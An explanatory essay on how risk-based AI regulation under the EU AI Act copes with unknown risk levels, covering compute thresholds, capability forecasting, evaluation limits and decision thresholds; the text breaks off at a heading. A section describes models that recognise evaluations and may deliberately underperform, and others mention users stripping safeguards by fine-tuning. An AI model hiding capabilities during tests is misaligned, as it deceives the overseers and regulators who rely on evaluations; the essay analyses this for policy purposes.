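# How proportionate regulation breaks down when an AI system's risk level is unknown

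## What proportionate regulation is and what it needs to know

Proportionate regulation imposes stricter legal duties where the risk is larger. A chemical works needs permits, monitoring and regular inspections, while a bookshop needs almost none of these. Governments like the approach because it spares harmless businesses the cost of rules written for dangerous ones, and because no regulator has the staff to inspect everybody. It has spread through environmental, food, workplace, banking and pensions supervision, and it shapes the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the first attempt at a comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. The approach requires somebody to know, at least roughly, how large a risk is before choosing the duties.

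For the most capable AI models, that precondition often fails. In September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Its hacking capabilities had raised concern, and Anthropic had released it only to a limited group, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Brussels had to negotiate for access, and the delay was three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The European Commission's enforcement powers had already taken effect on 2 August 2026, allowing it to demand documents from the developers of such models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. So the EU had to decide what duties should apply to such a model while its testers were still finding out what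 the model could do.

Access to a developer's test results is also not enough to establish a system's risk level, because the results depend on the developer's judgement about how thoroughly to test. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper is an opinion piece that argues for a public taxonomy of such choices, but this observation is sound.

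### Two meanings of proportionality

Lawyers and regulators use "proportionate" to mean different things. In EU law, proportionality is a test that a measure must pass. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps to reach its goal, necessary, meaning that no lighter measure would work as well, and balanced, meaning that its burden is not excessive for what it achieves. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union sets out the principle, limiting Union action to what its objectives require. The principle applies to an order to test a model as much as to a ban on selling one.

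Regulators more often use "proportionate" to describe how duties are allocated, with heavier duties and more inspections where the risk is higher. This is usually called risk-based regulation. Regulation can be proportionate in this sense and still impose a burden that no risk makes necessary, as when an official applies heavy duties to a harmless product because it falls in a high-risk category.

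The AI Act tries to satisfy the legal test through the allocation, sorting AI into legal tiers that each carry a fixed set of duties. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, compares these tiers with a rule from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, some risks are intolerable. Teichmann places the Act's outright bans in this category and also reads them as an application of the precautionary principle. Other risks are tolerable once the operator has reduced them until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The rest are broadly acceptable and need little or no oversight. The comparison fits the Act fairly well, but it also exposes a difficulty, because a regulator cannot weigh the cost of one more safeguard against the risk it removes without an estimate of that risk.

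### The parts of a risk-based framework

The standard description of how regulators do the allocating comes from Black and Baldwin's *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010), written shortly after the banking crisis damaged the reputation of Britain's risk-based financial supervisors. Black and Baldwin compared frameworks across countries and sectors and found five elements in all of them.

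A regulator first sets its objectives and defines risks as threats to them. It then decides its risk appetite, which is the kind and amount of risk it will tolerate. In practice, politics often drives this choice, since ministers and newspapers may tolerate less than the regulator assumed. Next, the regulator assesses how bad an adverse event would be and how likely it is. It usually assesses an activity's inherent risk separately from the quality of the firm's management, which can reduce or increase that risk. It then converts the assessment into a score or rank. Some regulators use three colours, like traffic lights, while the UK's Financial Services Authority had fifteen categories. Finally, the regulator uses the scores to allocate its inspectors and often to guide its enforcement.

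The scores deserve some suspicion because, as Black and Baldwin warn, a number can "conceal hesitancies and qualifications" in the judgement behind it. A reader can't tell from a "medium" alone whether it is based on thousands of past incidents or on a guess. Most assessors also do not record whether they expect the risk to rise or fall, though Canada's banking regulator, which requires its supervisors to state a "direction of travel", was a notable exception.

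Even a perfect score would not determine what the regulator should do. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, illustrates this in The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* with a hypothetical regulator that can choose only one of four options and knows all the numbers with near certainty.

| Option | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Benefit of acting | Cost of acting | Net benefit |
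|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | $100 | $10 | $55 | −$45 |
| B | 0.3 | $80 | $24 | $40 | −$16 |
| C | 0.5 | $60 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| D | 0.7 | $40 | $28 | $10 | $18 |

A regulator that prioritizes the biggest hazard picks A. One that prioritizes the biggest risk, meaning probability multiplied by harm, picks C. One that prioritizes the greatest net benefit picks D. All three approaches are "risk-based", and choosing among them is a policy decision that risk assessment cannot settle.

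Now suppose that the probability in the first row is unknown instead of 0.1. If the true probability is above 0.3, option A is the biggest risk as well as the biggest hazard. If it is above 0.73, option A also gives the best net benefit. Of the three rules, only the one that targets the biggest hazard still gives a firm answer, because it doesn't use the probability.

### How much a duty reduces the risk

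In Coglianese's table, the benefit of acting equals the whole risk, as if each option removed it completely. Regulation rarely does that, and Black and Baldwin drop the assumption in an example with two imaginary companies. Millco presents 80 units of risk. It has one site and well-organised managers who take instruction, so £5,000 of enforcement effort cuts its risk to 20 units. Scatterco presents 90 units. It has many sites and disorganised, unreceptive managers, so the same £5,000 cuts its risk only to 70.

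A regulator that always starts with the highest score spends its money on Scatterco and removes 20 units of risk, at £250 each. The same money spent on Millco would have removed 60 units, at about £83 each. The two firms together start at 170 units, so the first choice leaves 150 and the second leaves 110. The scores were correct, but the regulator that chose Scatterco went wrong because it didn't know how much its intervention would reduce the risk.

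Black and Baldwin call this missing factor "amenability" and recommend assessing it separately from the risk. Raising firms' scores for being stubborn shifts the regulator's priorities towards the cases where its money achieves least, while lowering them teaches firms that they benefit from resisting. A high score also doesn't show which kind of intervention will work. A well-meaning firm that knows little may respond to advice, whereas an ill-intentioned one may need a threat.

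The same question arises for AI, where a filter that blocks dangerous requests might make one model much safer but have little effect on another whose users can easily get round the filter. Two equally dangerous models could therefore justify different duties. But figures as exact as those in the example are available only in favourable conditions. Black and Baldwin say that a regulator may be able to calculate such returns when it knows the firm well and has seen many similar cases, as with some workplace accidents. For rare events, and for outcomes to which nobody can assign a probability, they expect the return on a regulator's effort to be "extremely hard to predict".

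### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Economists have had a name for that last group of cases for a century. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" only for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group that way. An insurer can predict with some confidence how many houses will burn down, though not which ones. A regulator of the most advanced AI models has few instances to count, and each new model differs from the last in what matters most, its capabilities.

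Knight conceded that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to how a person acts when facing one isolated decision, because that person turns an opinion into something like odds and acts on it anyway. His followers tend to leave this out, but it is a fair objection to treating uncertainty as wholly separate from risk. It is less useful to a regulator than to a gambler, because a regulator has to rank cases against each other and defend the ranking. An invented probability then carries the same weight as one based on observed frequencies when the regulator assigns inspectors.

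Andy Stirling, a researcher on science policy, divides incomplete knowledge further. *Keep it complex* (2010) argues that experts face pressure to reduce every kind of incomplete knowledge to a risk figure, and *Politics in the language of uncertainty* sets out four states. Under risk, people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. For example, a model can write working attack code, but nobody can estimate how often criminals will use it. Under ambiguity, people disagree about the outcomes themselves, such as what counts as harm or which harms matter most. A model that finds flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers, and counting its uses would not settle how to classify it. Under ignorance, nobody has thought of the relevant outcome, so nobody has tested for it.

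Stirling's nuclear example shows how far off a confident risk estimate can be. For many years, regulators used models that put the chance of a large radioactive release below one in 1,000,000 per reactor per year. Stirling calculates that the actual rate, after Chernobyl and Fukushima, is higher than one in 4,000. His figure rests on only four meltdowns at two sites, and counting Fukushima's three as one accident would halve it. Even then, the rate would be more than 100 times what the models estimated.

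*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainties, with probabilities and impacts that cannot be calculated. It contrasts them with meat inspection, where officials can test for *Salmonella*. The argument is weaker for narrow tools. For example, an employer can count how often a program for sorting job applications rejects qualified women, and a regulator can ask for the figures. The argument is much stronger for a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products, because nobody can list in advance all the uses whose outcomes would need counting.

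A regulator who sorts systems into tiers without adequate knowledge can make two kinds of mistake. Under-classification puts a system in a tier too light for its true risk, exposing people to a danger the rules should have reduced. Over-classification puts it in a tier too heavy, so the developer and its customers pay for protection they did not need. Regulators make both mistakes under ordinary risk too, but there they can review many past cases, count their errors and adjust.

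### The AI Act's two sorting systems

The AI Act deals with this problem by using two criteria. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

For AI systems, meaning the finished tools that people use, the tier depends mostly on the use. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. It imposes extensive duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a regulated product (Annex I) or because its use is on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III), which includes hiring, credit scoring and exam grading. Chatbots and deepfakes carry disclosure duties. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, carries no new obligations. Whether a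 system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies.

That method does not work for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. The Act instead classifies these models by whether they pose "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. Because capability is hard to measure directly, the law uses training compute as a proxy for risk. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) used to train a model. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion.

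Both the provider and the Commission can challenge the presumption. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notice, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if its argument is too weak, the model stays in the heavier tier. The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. After six months, a provider with new reasons may ask the Commission to reassess a designation. In principle, the Act can correct a classification that is too strict or too lenient, but either correction depends on somebody producing evidence about what the model can do.

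The two systems also follow different timetables. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement against providers of general-purpose models |
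| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I |

The duties for listed uses were delayed by sixteen months because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. The delay did not reflect any new view of the risks. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard. The delay also has a lasting effect, because a provider that puts the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without the new duties until it significantly changes the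 design.

For now, then, the Commission can enforce only the half of the Act that sorts by capability, and that half depends most on knowledge that arrives late. Recital 112, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, points out that developers allocate compute before training starts, so a provider can know before its model exists that it will cross the threshold. But according to Recital 111, people may better understand the full range of what a model can do once it is on the market or other companies have begun to work with it.

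## Why a model's dangerous capabilities are hard to know in advance

A company planning a new AI model can predict the model's average performance much better than it can predict any particular skill, and the dangerous capabilities that worry regulators are particular skills. This difference in predictability starts with how developers train language models.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, across a vast amount of text. Developers call its average error the loss. Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. The simplest form of this curve is L = αC^(−β), where L is the part of the loss that more training can remove, C is the compute, and α and β are constants that a developer can estimate from small models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves have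 held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss curve doesn't cover the second stage, post-training, in which developers turn the raw model into something useful, partly by rewarding it for good answers (reinforcement learning).

Even before post-training, a test score is harder to forecast than the loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for where the predictability disappears. They followed each question in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks from the model's raw probabilities to its final mark, using five families of models. On one benchmark, the raw probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability as a share of the total given to the listed answers, the figure fell to 40%. Marking each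 answer right or wrong weakened the link to compute further.

A model's test score is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers as well as to correct ones. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20%, but also raises the probability of a wrong answer from 5% to 25%. It now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the correct answer. To forecast the score, a developer would have to forecast both changes for every question.

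Regulators therefore tend to learn of dangerous capabilities late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that this is why the AI Act and other rules use training compute as a stand-in for them.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly at about 10²³. On a test of 57 school and professional subjects, models trained with around 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

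Another example shows how people can misread a model's failure. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, could not beat chance on a test of word meanings. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and proposed a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the test with the same kind of design and roughly ten times the compute.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Take a sum whose answer has ten digits, and let p be the probability that the model gets any one digit right. If the digits are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. (Digits aren't really independent, as the paper concedes, but the approximation reproduces the published curves well.)

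| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

A researcher who marks only whole answers sees almost no improvement over the first three rows and then a sharp jump, while one who counts wrong digits sees steady improvement throughout.

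The three researchers tested this idea on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, the jumps became smooth curves. When they added more test questions, even the small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of jumps, and that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the jumps others had reported. They also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

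Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. They agreed that exact marking can hide gradual improvement, but pointed out that jumps also appear on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues rescored two large knowledge tests with continuous metrics, including the metric that had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps. They still found that performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. The question is still open in late 2026, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

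The outcome of the dispute matters less to a regulator than its intensity suggests, because harm often depends on completing a whole task, which is what the harsh metric measures. If a cyberattack takes ten steps and fails when any one of them fails, a model that completes each step 80% of the time succeeds about once in nine attempts, and one that completes each step 99% of the time succeeds nine times in ten. A smooth improvement in the underlying skill can therefore produce a sharp rise in danger. The 2023 paper is still useful to regulators, because a test that gives credit for partial progress can show that a capability is approaching, but only if someone has already thought of the capability and written the test.

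### How good the forecasts have become

Forecasters have made progress since then, after a discouraging start. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Scores on one set of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one laboratory's experiments and an irregular one in another's.

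The best counter-evidence comes from *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple. They fitted a simple curve to results from smaller models, −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the share of correct answers (adjusted for guessing), C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They then used the curve to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average and by 5.6 points at worst, on a set of maths problems.

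The three sceptics also co-wrote *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a better method. The team trained a small neural network to forecast scores. Given the first fifth of a training run, it predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for the standard curve. It also worked on tasks it had not been trained on.

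Many capabilities rise smoothly and developers can forecast them well, so the claim that capabilities simply appear from nowhere is too strong. But these forecasting methods give little help with an ability at which every smaller model fails, which is where a regulator needs them most. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curve only to runs that already scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method of Hu and colleagues works only once the run is under way and somebody is testing for the skill. Both teams also worked only with models of at most 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a tenth as many as GPT-3 has.

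A good forecast can also go out of date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 models to estimate the best score that developers can get from a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the ceiling fitted to older models also held for newer ones. In mathematics, the ceiling kept rising as developers got more out of the same compute. A legal tier based on compute would not have reflected that improvement.

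Broad averages have the same weakness. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and the best score on it has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. But Epoch AI also found that the pace had nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low.

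A forecast of a model's general ability also does not identify the specific abilities that will come with it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss curve and predicted that further "transformative capabilities" would arrive within a specific range of loss. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He added that developers may not be testing for them today. This is ignorance in Stirling's sense, even though Pachocki can forecast loss very well.

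### Why a test result is a lower bound

Once a model exists, its developer can run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous. A model that succeeds has the capability, but a failure shows only that the testers' methods did not bring the capability out, and somebody with better methods may still do so. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists several methods that can change a result considerably: different prompts, fine-tuning (a little extra training) and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in stages).

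Post-training alone makes a large difference to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index, according to figures that Anthropic co-founder Kaplan published in December 2026 (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That gap equals about a year of frontier progress at the pace Epoch AI measured. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that when pretraining loss was held constant, the capabilities of models that anyone can download still improved about half as fast as those of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

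The size of the gain depends on the skill. Zhang and colleagues found that raw models already come close to their ceiling on tests of knowledge but fall far short of it in mathematics and following instructions. A regulator who tested a model straight after pretraining would therefore underestimate its reasoning much more than its knowledge.

Using more compute when a model runs can raise its performance without any new training. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of puzzles that had been extremely hard for earlier models, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute, according to a statement by the test's creator, François Chollet, that Willison (2024) reproduced. Krajewski and colleagues found that the chance of solving a programming problem also rises predictably with the number of tries, and rises faster for models with more training compute. A model that succeeds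 in 1% of independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred, which is good enough for an attacker who can easily check which attempt worked.

Testers can't rely on small models to show which methods will work best on large ones. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only when the model had been trained with more than about 10²³ operations. A tester who had tried the technique on a smaller model would have had good reason to drop it.

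Tests with too few trials can also miss meaningful capabilities, as Paskov and colleagues warn. If a model fails all 20 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Some tests are also now too easy to measure the most a model can do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

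Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. If the questions have leaked into the training data, the model may simply remember the answers. A score is therefore a reliable lower bound on capability only if the test is sound. Ruling a capability out is harder still, because a regulator can never try every method that might reveal it.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as their loss falls, and the main current methods of auditing their behaviour to become less effective. The problem is clearest in tests of what a model would do, which Paskov and colleagues distinguish from tests of what it could do.

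Suppose a new model breaks the rules of a test environment in 2% of scenarios, while its predecessor did so in 30%. The new model may be better behaved, or it may behave better only when it suspects a test. The lower figure is consistent with both explanations. Suspicion alone does not prove that a model acted differently, but if the model is suspicious in nearly every scenario, testers have few unsuspicious ones to compare.

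A model might also recognise a test of dangerous skills and deliberately underperform, in which case its score would look the same as that of a model without the skill. This possibility makes a failed test weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, and developers need that evidence to justify a lighter tier. Success on the test would still be just as convincing a sign that the model has the skill.

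### Ability, harm and safeguards

A regulator could not determine a model's risk level from a capability test alone, even a perfect one. The test would establish whether the model has a dangerous ability, but the regulator would need other kinds of evidence to judge whether that ability leads to harm in the world and whether the developer's safeguards hold.

The damage from a model that can write attack code depends on how often criminals use it, what else they need for an attack, and how quickly defenders repair the flaws. Researchers can run uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, but a trial with volunteers gives only a rough idea of what a determined group would do over several months. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because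 a model's capabilities depend on its context, its prompts and the tools that other companies connect to it. An ability can therefore cause little harm for a long time, until somebody builds the tool needed to exploit it.

Safeguards need to be tested separately from a model's capabilities, because they can fail even when the capabilities haven't changed. Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with requests for harmful content. Paskov and colleagues object that Meta did not account for users removing the safeguards, which fine-tuning lets them do cheaply. The result was therefore much less informative about a version altered by a malicious user than about the version Meta released.

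Testers who leave a model's safeguards switched on can also mistake a refusal for an inability. If the model declines to help with an attack and is reported only as having "failed" the test, the regulator can't tell whether it could have helped. A model that lacks the ability may call for no special duties, at least until somebody improves it. If the model has the ability but refuses to use it, its safety depends on that refusal, so the developer has to keep testing whether people can get round it.

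## What a wrong classification costs, and when the calculation fails

A regulator who can't tell whether a system is dangerous still has to put it in a tier, and the two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose there are only two tiers, with the following costs. The figures are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| Regulator's choice | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
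| Light tier | 0 | 200 |
| Heavy tier | 2 | 0 |

Over-classifying a safe system causes a loss of 2 through needless compliance work and delay, while under-classifying a dangerous one causes a loss of 200 through harm that heavier duties would have prevented. Classifying a system correctly causes no loss.

### The threshold for the heavy tier

Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, C_over the cost of over-classification and C_under the cost of under-classification. On average, the heavy tier costs (1 − p) × C_over and the light tier costs p × C_under. The heavy tier is therefore cheaper whenever p is greater than

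p* = C_over / (C_over + C_under).

In the example, p* is 2/202, or about 0.99%. If the regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that the system is dangerous, the expected loss is 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 under the heavy tier and 0.02 × 200 = 4 under the light tier. The regulator should choose the heavy tier, even though the system is 98% likely to be safe.

Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives the probabilities at which a doctor should withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing.

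Correct classification can also involve a loss. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example that assigns a loss of 95 to an undetected disease, 5 to an unneeded intervention, and 15 to a disease that doctors detect and treat. Treatment then prevents a loss of 80 instead of 95, which raises the threshold from 5% to 5.9%. For AI the effect could be much larger. If the heavy tier's duties prevented only half the harm from a dangerous model, p* would double to almost 2%. Black and Baldwin's "amenability" therefore affects the threshold, because the less the duties achieve, the more likely danger has to be before they are worth imposing.

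AI law does not set a value for p*. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that neither the AI Act nor the other major frameworks define acceptable risk numerically. Aviation standards, by contrast, allow a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. An AI regulator still applies some threshold, whether or not it states one. If it puts one model in the heavy tier at a 2% chance of being dangerous and leaves another in the light tier at 0.5%, it is treating under-classification as between 49 and 199 times as bad as over-classification.

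### What a test is worth

A test can lower the expected cost if its result would change the regulator's decision. Take a test with 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of dangerous systems, and 90% specificity, meaning that it passes 90% of safe ones. Among 1,000 systems with a 2% chance of danger, it would give these results on average:

| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
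| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Passed | 4 | 882 | 0.45% |

If a system passes the test, the probability that it is dangerous falls below p*, so the regulator can put systems that pass in the light tier and the rest in the heavy tier. The 98 safe systems in the heavy tier cost 196, and the four dangerous ones in the light tier cost 800. The average cost across all systems is then about 1.00 per system, compared with 1.96 without the test. The test is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.96 per system, including the cost of any delay.

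Now suppose the sensitivity is only 50%, because the testers' methods are weak or the models can detect the test. Ten dangerous systems pass along with the 882 safe ones, so a system that passes has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. This is still above p*, so the regulator should use the heavy tier whatever the result. Below about 56% sensitivity, this test cannot change which tier the regulator should use.

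Real tests can fall below that level. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a harmful model would give no harmful answers on a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 attempts would go undetected 0.5% of the time. One that does so once in 1,000 attempts would go undetected 59% of the time, so the test's sensitivity to it is only 41%. This would be too low for the example even if the test never flagged a safe system.

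Kaur also works out how many clean results would justify releasing a model when missing a danger is 100 times as bad as delaying unnecessarily, the same ratio as in the example. The calculation compares a harmful model with one that misbehaves half as often, and assumes at the start that the two are equally likely. If the harmful model misbehaves once in 100 attempts, the tester needs 915 clean results. The number rises to 9,204 if it misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, and to 92,097 if it does so once in 10,000. If the initial chance of danger is 2% instead, the clean results only have to halve the odds of danger, and the numbers fall to about 140, 1,430 and 14,300. All these totals assume that the trials are independent, but many test prompts are variations on one another.

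The regulator can use any of these figures only if it knows the test's sensitivity. Testers can measure sensitivity by running the test on a model they know has the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

### When the estimates straddle the threshold

The calculation fails when credible estimates of p lie on both sides of p*. An estimate is credible here if the available evidence doesn't rule it out. Suppose some experts put the chance of danger at 0.1% and others at 5%, and nobody can show that either group is wrong.

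| Estimated chance of danger | Cost of light tier | Cost of heavy tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 2% | 4.00 | 1.96 |
| 5% | 10.00 | 1.90 |

The developer can cite the first row to argue that the heavy tier costs ten times as much as the light one, and a critic can cite the last row to argue that the light tier costs five times as much as the heavy one. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, so each can defend their preferred tier as proportionate.

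A wide range of estimates doesn't cause this problem by itself. If the estimates ran from 2% to 50%, the experts would disagree far more about the danger, but all of them would choose the heavy tier. If they ran from 0.01% to 0.5%, all would choose the light one. Uncertainty about costs can make the calculation fail even when everyone agrees on p. If the harm from a dangerous system could be anything from 20 to 2,000, then p* could be anything from 9.1% down to 0.1%, and an agreed estimate of 2% would not determine which tier to choose.

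Chemical regulators have the same difficulty. In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) modelled a regulator that wants to keep risk below a target. It acts if the range of risk estimates from the 5th to the 95th percentile lies above the target, leaves the chemical alone if the range lies below it, and can't decide if the range includes it. When the regulator knew almost nothing about a chemical's toxicity beforehand, a one-year test produced a clear answer in 5.7% of cases, and a more precise five-year test did so in 18.8%.

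The AI test in the example would not resolve the dispute either. If the system passed, the estimates would fall to between 0.02% and 1.16%. If the test flagged it, they would rise to between 0.8% and 30%. Both ranges still include 0.99%. The test is useful only to a regulator whose starting estimate lies between about 0.12% and 4.3%, the equivalents of Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds for testing and for treating without a test. The two groups of experts start just outside those limits, so neither would change its mind. A test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would settle the dispute whatever the result, provided that both groups trusted those figures.

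A regulator could also take a weighted average of the estimates. It would choose the heavy tier if it gave the 5% estimate more than about 18% of the weight and the 0.1% estimate the rest. Hagiwara and colleagues' second imaginary regulator, which balances expected costs and benefits, always decides in roughly this way. But the developer can dispute the weights as easily as the estimates. Ziosi and colleagues list how to choose a method for such decisions as an open problem in managing the risks of advanced AI.

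### Rules that need no probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed rules for cases where nobody can agree on the probabilities. The simplest is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 2 in the heavy tier and 200 in the light one, so the regulator picks the heavy tier.

Minimax regret is generally a less pessimistic rule. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice would have, and the regulator picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example the best choice always costs 0, so regret equals cost and the regulator again picks the heavy tier. It will pick that tier for every system that might be dangerous, as long as under-classification costs more than over-classification. A spam filter with a one-in-a-billion chance of danger would be treated the same as a model that had already written working attack code, and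 the regulator would in effect have only one tier. *Maximin Safety* (2015) proposes instead favouring a large margin from the worst outcome. With only two tiers this produces a tie, because each tier is the worse choice in one of the two cases.

Minimax regret works better if the regulator keeps the range of credible probabilities and discards only the weights within it. With a range from 0.1% to 5%, choosing the heavy tier would cost 1.8 more than necessary if the true figure is 0.1%. Choosing the light tier would cost 8.1 more than necessary if the true figure is 5%, so the regulator picks the heavy tier. In general, this version of the rule picks the heavy tier when the midpoint of the range exceeds p*. If the estimates ran from 0.1% to 1.2%, the midpoint would be 0.65% and the regulator would pick the light tier.

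This restores the tiers, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever supplies the most extreme estimate. In the example, one credible estimate above about 2% puts a system in the heavy tier, however many experts think the danger is negligible. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises this concern about AI, asking what follows if a regulator dramatically overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe. The example suggests that overestimating is the smaller mistake for a single system, at 1.8 against 8.1, but a regulator that overestimated the risk of every system would soon lose that advantage.

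### When it pays to wait

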